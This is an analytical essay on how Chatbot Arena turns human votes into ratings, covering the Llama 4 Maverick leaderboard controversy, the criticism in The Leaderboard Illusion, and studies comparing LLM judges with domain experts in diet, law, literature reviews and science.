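On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023, visitors type any request, read two models' answers side by side, and then vote for one, call a tie, or reject both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that visitors cannot favour a model for its reputation, because the site shows the models' names only after the vote. But they can still favour an answer for its length, layout or charm. In April 2025 Meta took second place on the site's leaderboard with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd.

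Researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego built Chatbot Arena, which later became a company called LMArena and was renamed Arena in January 2026. The company has counted tens of millions of comparisons between more than 400 models. According to Founded's *The university side project that became the world's referee of AI models*, it is now worth $1.7 billion.

### How votes become ratings

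A simple count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. At first the site therefore used Elo ratings, which chess players use. Its first table, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published in *Chatbot Arena: Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild* (2023), covered one week of votes and had Vicuna, the ChatGPT imitator, in first place. The organisers later switched to the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the ratings at once to the whole record of votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give each model a strength ξ and use the same logistic function σ that reward models use:

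P(A beats B) = σ(ξ_A − ξ_B)

The leaderboard shows these strengths on a chess-like scale. If A leads B by *d* points, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of votes, because 1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)) = 1/1.891. A lead of 100 points means winning 64%. The ratings also predict results for pairs of models that voters have never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of votes against C.

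These percentages count each tie as half a win for each model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain that the site counts each decisive vote as two matches with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss. A model that wins 40% of its votes, loses 34% and ties the other 26% would therefore have a 53% share. The scale has no natural zero, so the organisers fixed it by giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114. A rating shows how much voters prefer a model to its rivals, so it would stay the same if every model became more accurate, or more misleading, to the same degree.

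### The founders' check against expert verdicts

By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. To check the quality of these votes, Chiang and colleagues asked experts to rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who did not know which model had written which answer. They were told to check facts carefully with a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair of answers. They were therefore more careful than most visitors, though not necessarily specialists in the subject of each request.

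Users agreed with the individual experts 73% to 83% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other on 90% of the comparisons with Llama 2 and 79% of those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the experts' disagreements to requests without a single right answer, and most of the remaining gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

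These are GPT-4 Turbo's win rates according to each kind of rater:

| Rater | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 78.8% | 79.4% |

All the raters clearly preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2, but the users understated its lead. Their votes put it about 250 points ahead, while the experts' average verdict would put the lead at about 350. Google's crowd workers had made a similar mistake with German translations.

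The agreement rates look weaker after a correction for chance, because GPT-4 Turbo won so often. Leaving ties aside, its win rates against Llama 2 imply that users and the first expert would agree 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 72.8% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is slightly below zero. The other three comparisons between users and experts give kappas of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.42, while the two experts reach 0.51 with each other on one opponent and only 0.16 on the other. These rough figures from a small sample suggest that a single vote is a poor guide to which answer an expert would prefer, although many votes together are enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

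GPT-4 Turbo was also much better than both of its opponents. Models at the top of the leaderboard differ far less, and many requests hardly test those differences. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge an older version of GPT-4 against Llama 2 70B on 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. When two answers are about equally useful, presentation is more likely to decide the vote.

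### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. The announcement, which the independent researcher Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, credited its Maverick model with a score of 1,417 on LMArena, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. It said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", and Meta's documentation added that the company had optimised this version "for conversationality". But many readers missed the distinction, as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports. Willison, who was one of them, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he could not use the model that had earned it.

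LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In them, the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version placed 32nd when LMArena tested it. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that this was behind older rivals such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

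LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what it expected from developers. The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and blamed the model's uneven quality on early problems with the software that ran it. Mark Zuckerberg was more direct about the leaderboard in a podcast interview that Willison quoted on 1 May, saying that the released version "actually has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

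The case shows that tuning a model for voters can move it far up the leaderboard. It is weaker evidence that voters misjudged quality, because the experimental version has no published scores on tests with known answers to compare with its votes. Some of its extra votes may have come from answers that really were clearer or friendlier.

The released model ranked 32nd in Chatbot Arena but did well on combined benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page that combines many benchmarks into one index, ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a similar index, according to The Decoder. Voters may therefore have overrated the tuned version and underrated the released one.

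Maverick also handled long texts poorly. In a test of how well models follow long stories, it answered only 28.1% of questions correctly with 120,000 tokens of text, against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Visitors to Chatbot Arena could hardly have noticed this weakness because the site limited requests to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens of English.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Three weeks after the launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader criticism of the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many unnamed versions of a model at once and make public only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025 alone, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43. Google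 had ten variants between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. The abstract of the later conference version describes one developer that tested 27 private variants before making one public in second place.

Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if all the variants are the same. Suppose that voters like *N* variants equally, with a true rating of θ, and that each measured rating contains an independent random error with a standard error of *s* points. The expected value of the highest measured rating is then

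θ + *c*(*N*) × *s*

where *c*(*N*) is the average of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 equally good variants will therefore score about two standard errors too high.

The standard error is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, with no ties. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. If 27 variants each received 3,000 votes, the winner's rating would be about 13 points too high. That rating would predict that the winner gets 52% of votes against an equally good rival, instead of 50%.

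Singh and colleagues tested the effect on Chatbot Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

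Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their difference was statistical noise. That is right, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores gains from the noise. Arena's better argument is that the benefit is small and temporary. It calculates that a developer who tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, an advantage that disappears as new votes arrive. The simple formula above gives 14 points, or slightly less if some votes are ties, so Arena's figure is plausible.

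Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains. They claim an increase of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Both figures come from a simulation in which the variants differ in quality, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the size of those differences arbitrarily.

How quickly the advantage fades depends on how the site treats the votes from testing. Arena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 more votes after its release, but only if its developer had tested more than ten models at the same time. If the site keeps all 3,000 votes from testing, 60% of the original error would remain when the mark came off.

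New votes remove only the part of the advantage that is due to chance. A developer can also test variants with different styles and release the one voters like best. New votes would not erase that variant's lead, because voters do prefer it. Arena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. That argument is persuasive if "best" means most liked, but if voters reward length or confidence more than accuracy, private testing helps developers find the variant that best exploits this bias. Maverick's fall from second to 32nd looks more like an effect of tuning than of chance, since a dozen points would rarely move a model 30 places.

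In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed by the organisers' first response on social media. They stressed that they published only the score of the model a developer released, which he thought did not address the problem of choosing among dozens of tests. He wanted a footnote for each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores. Singh and colleagues went further and recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

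Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics, including the lead researchers, worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say their experience of submitting models prompted the study. Others came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which also develops models. The organisers depended on their site's reputation and on cooperation with the companies it ranked. Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

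### What training on Arena data improved

Battles also give developers data they can use in training, because a company that runs its own model for the site receives every request sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. The 83 models released with their weights, but without everything needed to rebuild them, received 29.7% in total. Visitors often repeat earlier requests, which makes old data more useful. Of the requests sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

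To test how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7B Cohere model with the same amount of training but different shares of examples from Chatbot Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that the Berkeley researchers had used to test imitation models.

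| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had adapted to the leaderboard without improving more broadly. Arena objected that the experiment cannot show what would happen on the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model instead of human voters. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's, but that correlation describes models in general and may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data.

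The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the answers to ArenaHard's requests did not improve. Imitation training had not raised MMLU scores either, and ArenaHard tests different abilities, including programming and problem-solving. An expert could have checked a sample of the answers, or a program could have run the code, but the study reports only GPT-4o's preferences. It therefore shows a large gain in those preferences, but the reference labels that showed no gain were MMLU's, which measure something else.

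Part of the dispute over data was about definitions. Arena complained that the critics had put open models' share at 8.8%, when its own statistics showed 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for models whose developers had released everything needed to rebuild them, and counts models with published weights separately. Together the two groups come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

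The critics also raised a problem that affects even ratings that nobody has gamed. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same across battles, but the requests on the site have changed. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues found that the site had practically stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, often without an announcement. Such a model's rating reflects the requests made while it was being shown, and because all ratings depend on one another, it can distort those of newer models. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the rest.

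### Two votes that changed the leader

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing just two made two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top.

In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model, once to Vicuna 13B, which ranked 43rd, and once to the model ranked 45th. Upsets like these affect ratings strongly because the Bradley–Terry model adjusts a rating according to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. A loss counts as 0, so losing to an equal opponent, with a predicted result of 0.5, gives a difference of 0.5. Losing with a predicted 95% chance of winning gives a difference of 0.95, almost twice as large. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used to review the two votes, classed them as untypical of what most users would prefer.

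The finding is less alarming than it sounds. Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never have changed the order. The two leaders were also versions of the same model with nearly identical ratings, so swapping them would not have misled anyone about their quality. When the researchers applied the same method to basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. Basketball scores contain no errors from poor taste or lack of expertise, so a ranking can be this fragile even when every result is right.

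Expert labels produced a more robust ranking. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 expert judgements, or 2.7%, to change the leader. With model judges, they had to remove 40 of 2,400, or 1.7%. The researchers suggest that the experts and the questions both helped. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 and Claude, came from different companies. Wider gaps between the models could explain much of the difference.

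Deliberate manipulation is a more practical danger than two odd votes. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which adding a few hundred false votes to 1.7 million real ones changed the top of the leaderboard. Another study found that attackers could recognise which model had written an answer even though the names were hidden, and so vote consistently for their favourite. Careless voters matter less. When researchers replaced 10% of votes with random ones, two of the models they followed moved by up to five places.

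### Style control and other remedies

LMArena's main answer to the influence of presentation is style control, which accounts for length and formatting when it calculates the ratings. In outline, the prediction for each vote then has two parts:

P(A beats B) = σ(difference in strength + effect of difference in style)

If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the calculation attributes that advantage to length and subtracts it from the ratings of models that write long answers. For example, if a model leads by 70 points and 40 of those come from its longer answers, its adjusted lead is 30 points.

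With style control, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. The version that Meta released was still far lower, at 32nd, so length and formatting probably account for only a small part of the gain from tuning. A cheerful tone, compliments and apparent certainty can also win votes, and correcting for length doesn't remove their effect. Some longer answers win because they include something useful, and style control may remove part of that advantage too. It also doesn't check whether an answer is true.

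Rankings based only on expert-level requests address a different weakness by leaving out the film recommendations and small talk on which most models do equally well. People who make expert-level requests are also more likely to know the subject, but the site does not check voters' qualifications. A question about a rare drug interaction might come from a doctor testing the model or from a worried patient who does not know the answer.

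Other voters might also judge differently. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly researchers and hobbyists, and Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Scale AI, which sells labelled data to AI developers, runs a rival leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, that also ranks models by people's preferences. A broader group of voters can correct for the interests of enthusiasts, but not for errors that most people in both groups would miss.

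Arena's products in 2026 include AutoEval, which predicts how people would vote. It should be faster and cheaper than waiting for visitors to vote, but even a perfect predictor would reproduce the voters' mistakes along with their preferences. Developers who use such a predictor while training a model would in effect use it as a reward model, with the same risks.

Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out requests that do not distinguish between the models, and sending specialised questions to people who can judge them. The last change would come closest to replacing cheap labels with expert ones, but it would give up some of the low cost and openness that made the site popular.

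### The case for ordinary users as judges

The founders do not regard ordinary users as a cheap substitute for experts. LMArena, in its introduction to the site, calls human preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex" and concludes that "everyone should have the ability to contribute to AI progress". The description of *Beyond Leaderboards* (2025), an AI + a16z podcast with three of the founders, raises the question of whether the best way to test models is to let millions of people use them and vote.

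Chiang and colleagues give more practical reasons. A fixed benchmark can leak into training data, making high scores less meaningful, while Arena visitors keep writing new requests. Benchmarks with known answers also leave out much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a poem or a travel plan. For these requests, a user's preference is better evidence of quality than a benchmark score, and an expert's verdict may be just another preference.

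The argument is weaker for questions that have right and wrong answers, because in the founders' own check, users sometimes overlooked factual errors. A single rating covers both kinds of request, so readers cannot tell from it whether a model gained by writing better poems or by making its mistakes harder to notice. Chiang and colleagues also say their study measured helpfulness but not safety.

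Users also show their preferences through the models they choose to use. Willison reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested looking at OpenRouter, a service through which companies and individuals pay for access to many models and can easily switch between them. Its customers have real tasks and a reason to choose well. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was OpenRouter's most used model of the month but ranked 20th on Chatbot Arena. Usage is also an imperfect measure of quality because it depends partly on price, and Willison warns that a single large customer could shift OpenRouter's ranking by changing models.

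## Model judges compared with domain experts

Many developers now use model judges instead of human votes. Like Arena's AutoEval, these judges are cheaper and faster than people but can repeat human mistakes, as GPT-4 did when it rated the ChatGPT imitators. Model judges agreed with people over 80% of the time on general chat in 2023, and developers often cite this figure to defend using them, but studies of specialist subjects have often found much lower agreement.

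### How developers prompt and check a judge

A developer gives the judge a user's request, one or more answers, and instructions for assessing them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, for example out of 10. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a solution to compare the answers with. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when there are many models, since ten models form 45 pairs. Single-answer grading scales better but can miss small differences between answers.

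Researchers test model judges for bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, then showed each pair of answers to model judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46%, and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 usually chose whichever answer came first. This was a hard test because the two answers were often nearly alike. A simple remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

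In another test, the researchers padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list already in each answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version for 21 of the answers, but GPT-4 did so for only two.

These checks avoid the expense of hiring an expert, but they show only that a judge is consistent or resists a known trick. A judge that passes them could still accept false statements.

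### Where the 80% figure comes from

To compare GPT-4's verdicts with people's, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students. The raters compared six models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-bench, which cover writing, mathematics, programming and other subjects. Zheng and colleagues call these raters experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, but they assigned the questions at random instead of matching them to the raters' fields.

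| Who is compared | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two judges who guess | 50% | 33% |

The well-known agreement figure excludes ties, which here means every comparison in which the person or GPT-4 picked no winner, or in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were shown in the other order. This removes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person slightly more often than another person did, which is a good result for general chat.

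The choice of models also made agreement easier, because the six ranged from GPT-4 to the original LLaMA. GPT-4 and the raters agreed about 70% of the time on closely matched models and nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better. A developer comparing this month's version with last month's can expect agreement closer to 70%.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could help people judge better. But raters in Wen and colleagues' study also found reasons to accept wrong answers, so a rater's change of mind is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right.

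The same paper contains a less famous result, which shows GPT-4's scores moving separately from a test with known answers:

| Version of LLaMA 7B | GPT-4's score out of 10 | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.74 | 35.2% |
| Trained on 3,000 selected conversations | 5.95 | 37.3% |
| Trained on the full set of conversations | 6.00 | 47.1% |

A small set of conversations more than doubled GPT-4's score but raised the exam result by only two points. Much of that first rise was probably a real improvement, since the base model could barely hold a conversation. The full set contained 77 times as much text. It added another ten points on the exam, but GPT-4's score hardly moved. Anyone who relied on the score would have concluded that the extra training was useless. (The Berkeley researchers found no such exam gain from similar data, so the two studies disagree about how much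 knowledge these conversations add.)

### Diet, mental health and law

Agreement was lower when specialists judged answers in their own fields. Registered dietitians agreed with the model judges' overall preference between two answers about diet 68% of the time, and clinical psychologists agreed 64% of the time on answers about mental health. If chance agreement is 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.36 and 0.28.

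In a larger comparison, with 70,000 ratings of mental-health support, four model judges gave systematically higher scores than human experts. Their scores tracked the experts' well on guidance and informativeness, less precisely on empathy, and sometimes unreliably on safety and relevance. Uniformly generous scores would not change the ranking of two chatbots, but an unsuitable chatbot could pass a fixed threshold. Unreliable safety scores are a worse problem, because a single dangerous reply can matter more than many helpful ones.

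The evidence from law is much thinner. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) used ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two automatic methods and a legal expert each picked out passages to explain the finding in each case, producing 30 documents. A second legal expert then decided whether the passages in each document supported the finding and whether they were enough to reach it.

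Three open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, answered the same questions. Their agreement with the second expert ranged from a kappa of −0.23 to 0.40. The best result had a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be almost nil or fairly good. Because only one expert gave verdicts, the study also cannot show how often another expert would have agreed. The models were already old in 2026. Namazov and colleagues chose open models so that others could reproduce the work, and kept the sample small because the expert annotation cost thousands of euros.

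When Mixtral and Gemma judged whether the passages were sufficient, they at first agreed only slightly (kappa 0.19). The researchers then showed them the expert's verdicts on four other cases, with polished versions of the expert's explanations, and the models' agreement with each other rose to 0.87. Gemma's agreement with the expert also rose, from −0.03 to 0.21, but Mixtral's slipped from 0.22 to 0.19. The examples apparently gave the two models a common standard that was still far from the expert's. This pair was the most extreme, and agreement between the models in other pairs reached at most 0.59.

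### Literature reviews written by people and models

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger group of experts: 105 researchers who had experience writing AI papers and were matched to topics they knew. In about 3,000 blind comparisons, they chose between two literature reviews, each written by people or by one of nine AI systems, and answered five questions about them. When the experts compared a human review with an AI one and preferred one overall, they chose the AI review only 23% of the time.

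The researchers then had an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, judge 500 of the comparisons with a simple prompt. They added a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to measure agreement between judges.

| Question | Judge and expert | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
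| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that judges can check coverage moderately well but fail on work that requires synthesis, such as structure and research suggestions. Their figures on individual comparisons suggest otherwise. The judge matched an expert on research suggestions and support for claims about as well as a second expert did, because the experts barely agreed with each other. It failed most clearly on coverage and overall usefulness, where experts agreed more than 80% of the time and the judge matched them only about 60% of the time. Scoring explains part of this gap, because the judge received half a point whenever the expert saw no winner, which pulls its figures towards 50%. Zhao and colleagues also write that experts agreed more than judges did on structure and research suggestions, but their table shows the opposite.

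The judge's overall ranking was wrong mainly because it placed the human reviews too low. Experts ranked them first, while the judge ranked them eighth out of ten, with 310 rating points against 2,490 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The judge and the experts ranked the nine AI systems in the same order except for two swapped neighbouring pairs, which gives a rank correlation of 0.97. With the human reviews included, the published ratings give a correlation of 0.64, though the paper reports 0.467.

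Zhao and colleagues suspect that the judge scored model-like fluency as quality. Automatic translation metrics had a similar problem with human translations in 2021. A developer could therefore use this judge to choose between two AI systems and get much the same answer as from experts, but the judge would be wrong by a wide margin about whether AI reviews were as good as human ones.

The reported correlation of 0.467 also describes only one judge. With the same kind of simple prompt, GPT-5.4 reached 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.81 on overall usefulness. But GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on support for claims, so a stronger model did not help with every question.

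### Why judges can agree and be wrong

Two judges who often agree look trustworthy, and they would be if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of two judges picks the better answer with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

On overall usefulness, Zhao and colleagues' judge matched an expert 61% of the time. Two such judges with independent errors would agree on 0.61² + 0.39² = 52% of comparisons, but the two models agreed on 75%. Someone who saw only that 75% and assumed independent errors would calculate that each judge was right 85% of the time. The calculation is rough because of how the study scored ties, and it treats the expert as correct. Even so, 75% agreement is too high to explain without shared errors.

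Models are likely to share errors because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors using answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models scored each of 1,182 answers. The paper does not describe these people as subject experts, so it measures agreement with human raters more generally.

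| What they scored | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Agreement was measured by correlation. The model judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on the task's requirements, which a rater can verify. They reached only 66% on hallucinations and 58% on acceptable language, although they agreed with one another about as much as people did. The answers, judges and people were the same for all three criteria, so differences between judges or samples cannot explain the gap.

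Mukherjee and colleagues describe this as a difference between objective and subjective questions, but whether an answer contains a hallucination is often an objective matter. The human raters may have agreed so little because they could not easily check the answers for invented facts. The study also classed only one question as verifiable, and the size of the gap varied greatly between languages, almost disappearing in Telugu.

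Averaging several judges is a natural response to an unreliable one, but it cannot remove an error that they all share. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how close such averages came to the mean score of two people. They report the results as angles between sets of scores, and the cosine of each angle gives the correlation:

| What they scored | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (estimate) | Another person |
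|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Mukherjee and colleagues stress that no number of these judges would match another person on the last two questions. The remaining shortfall is small, though, and five judges already beat a single person on the first question. But comparing five judges with one person favours the judges, because averaging reduces the random error in their scores. A panel of five people would be a fairer comparison.

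Using judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. In a related test on health advice, each of the three most similar pairs of judges consisted of models from different companies. Across 2,430 pairs of answers, the judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.445 and with people at only 0.128.

Agreement between judges is still appealing as a first filter because it takes little effort to measure. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* to choose judges for a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. They compared three models that a college could run on its own computers with two commercial models, and favoured those whose scores were closest to the commercial models' scores. Two of the three college-run models passed on six of seven measures.

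One of the commercial judges reported hallucinations that no other judge found, and the procedure flagged this as a problem. The reports may well have been false alarms, but the scores would look the same if only that judge had enough dental knowledge to detect a real error. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree and still be wrong, and that no dental hygiene expert had graded the answers. They propose that experts grade them as a final stage, without seeing the judges' scores. Bavaresco (2025) likewise concluded that researchers should carefully validate models against human judgements before using them as evaluators.

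### Judges that matched the experts

In some recent studies, a model judge agreed with experts as well as the experts agreed with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes ideas for AI research. Another AI system ran preliminary experiments on each idea and wrote a report, and GPT-5.5 judged which of two reports was better. To check GPT-5.5's verdicts, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. They judged ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair, using the same criteria as GPT-5.5.

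The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the experts' majority on eight of the ten pairs. These results are encouraging, but ten pairs is a very small sample. A judge guessing at random would match at least eight majorities about 5% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%. Because the experts often disagreed, another five might have produced a different majority on some pairs. AI also wrote every report, so the test could not detect a bias against human writing like the one in the literature reviews.

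The dietitians' agreement with model judges was also 68%. A judge's agreement rate with experts means little unless it is compared with how often experts agree with one another about the same outputs.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, gave models scientific data and asked for a formula that explained it. A formula can fit the data well and still make no scientific sense. On one nuclear-physics task, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

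GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each formula was scientifically valid by checking it against a fixed list of requirements. The researchers took these requirements from published papers, and human reviewers verified them. The judge could also run code, for example to see how a formula behaved at extreme values. In another task, models had to discover a hidden formula through simulated experiments, and the judge compared their answers with the correct one.

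Five domain experts labelled a sample of 135 items for each kind of judgement. The judge agreed with the expert majority with a kappa of 0.82 on validity and 0.84 on recovery of the hidden formula, though the second figure gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-4.1 reached a kappa of 0.77 in deciding whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. All three values were within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

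### Reference answers, rubrics and examples

The judge in Huang and colleagues' study had an easier task than deciding which of two essays is more useful. People had already settled what counted as valid, and the judge had to apply their decisions. It also worked with formulas, which a program can test. Using a newer model may also have helped, so we can't tell which advantage mattered most by comparing this study with the legal one. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative.

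Zheng and colleagues ran one with reference answers in 2023. They showed GPT-4 wrong solutions to ten mathematics questions, twice each with the order of the answers swapped, and counted how often it accepted them:

| What GPT-4 did | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|
| Graded the answers directly | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the problem first, with the answers in view | 6 of 20 |
| Compared the answers with a solution it had written separately | 3 of 20 |

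GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but seeing a wrong solution misled it. Even when it worked through the problem first, it often repeated the mistake in the solution it had been shown. Having it write its own solution without seeing the others largely prevented this. But if the judge can't solve the problem, its reference answer will also be wrong, and someone who knows the subject has to supply a correct one.

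Rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, can help when no single answer is correct. According to DeShong and colleagues, evaluators of health models now give model judges criteria written by experts. For an item such as "advises the patient to seek emergency care", the judge checks whether the reply contains that advice, and an expert has already decided that it should. But a rubric covers only what its writer foresaw, so a reply could satisfy every item and still recommend a dangerous dose. Some items also leave the difficult judgement to the model. For example, "supports its claims with relevant citations" resembles a question in *LitReview Arena* on which GPT-5.4 did poorly.

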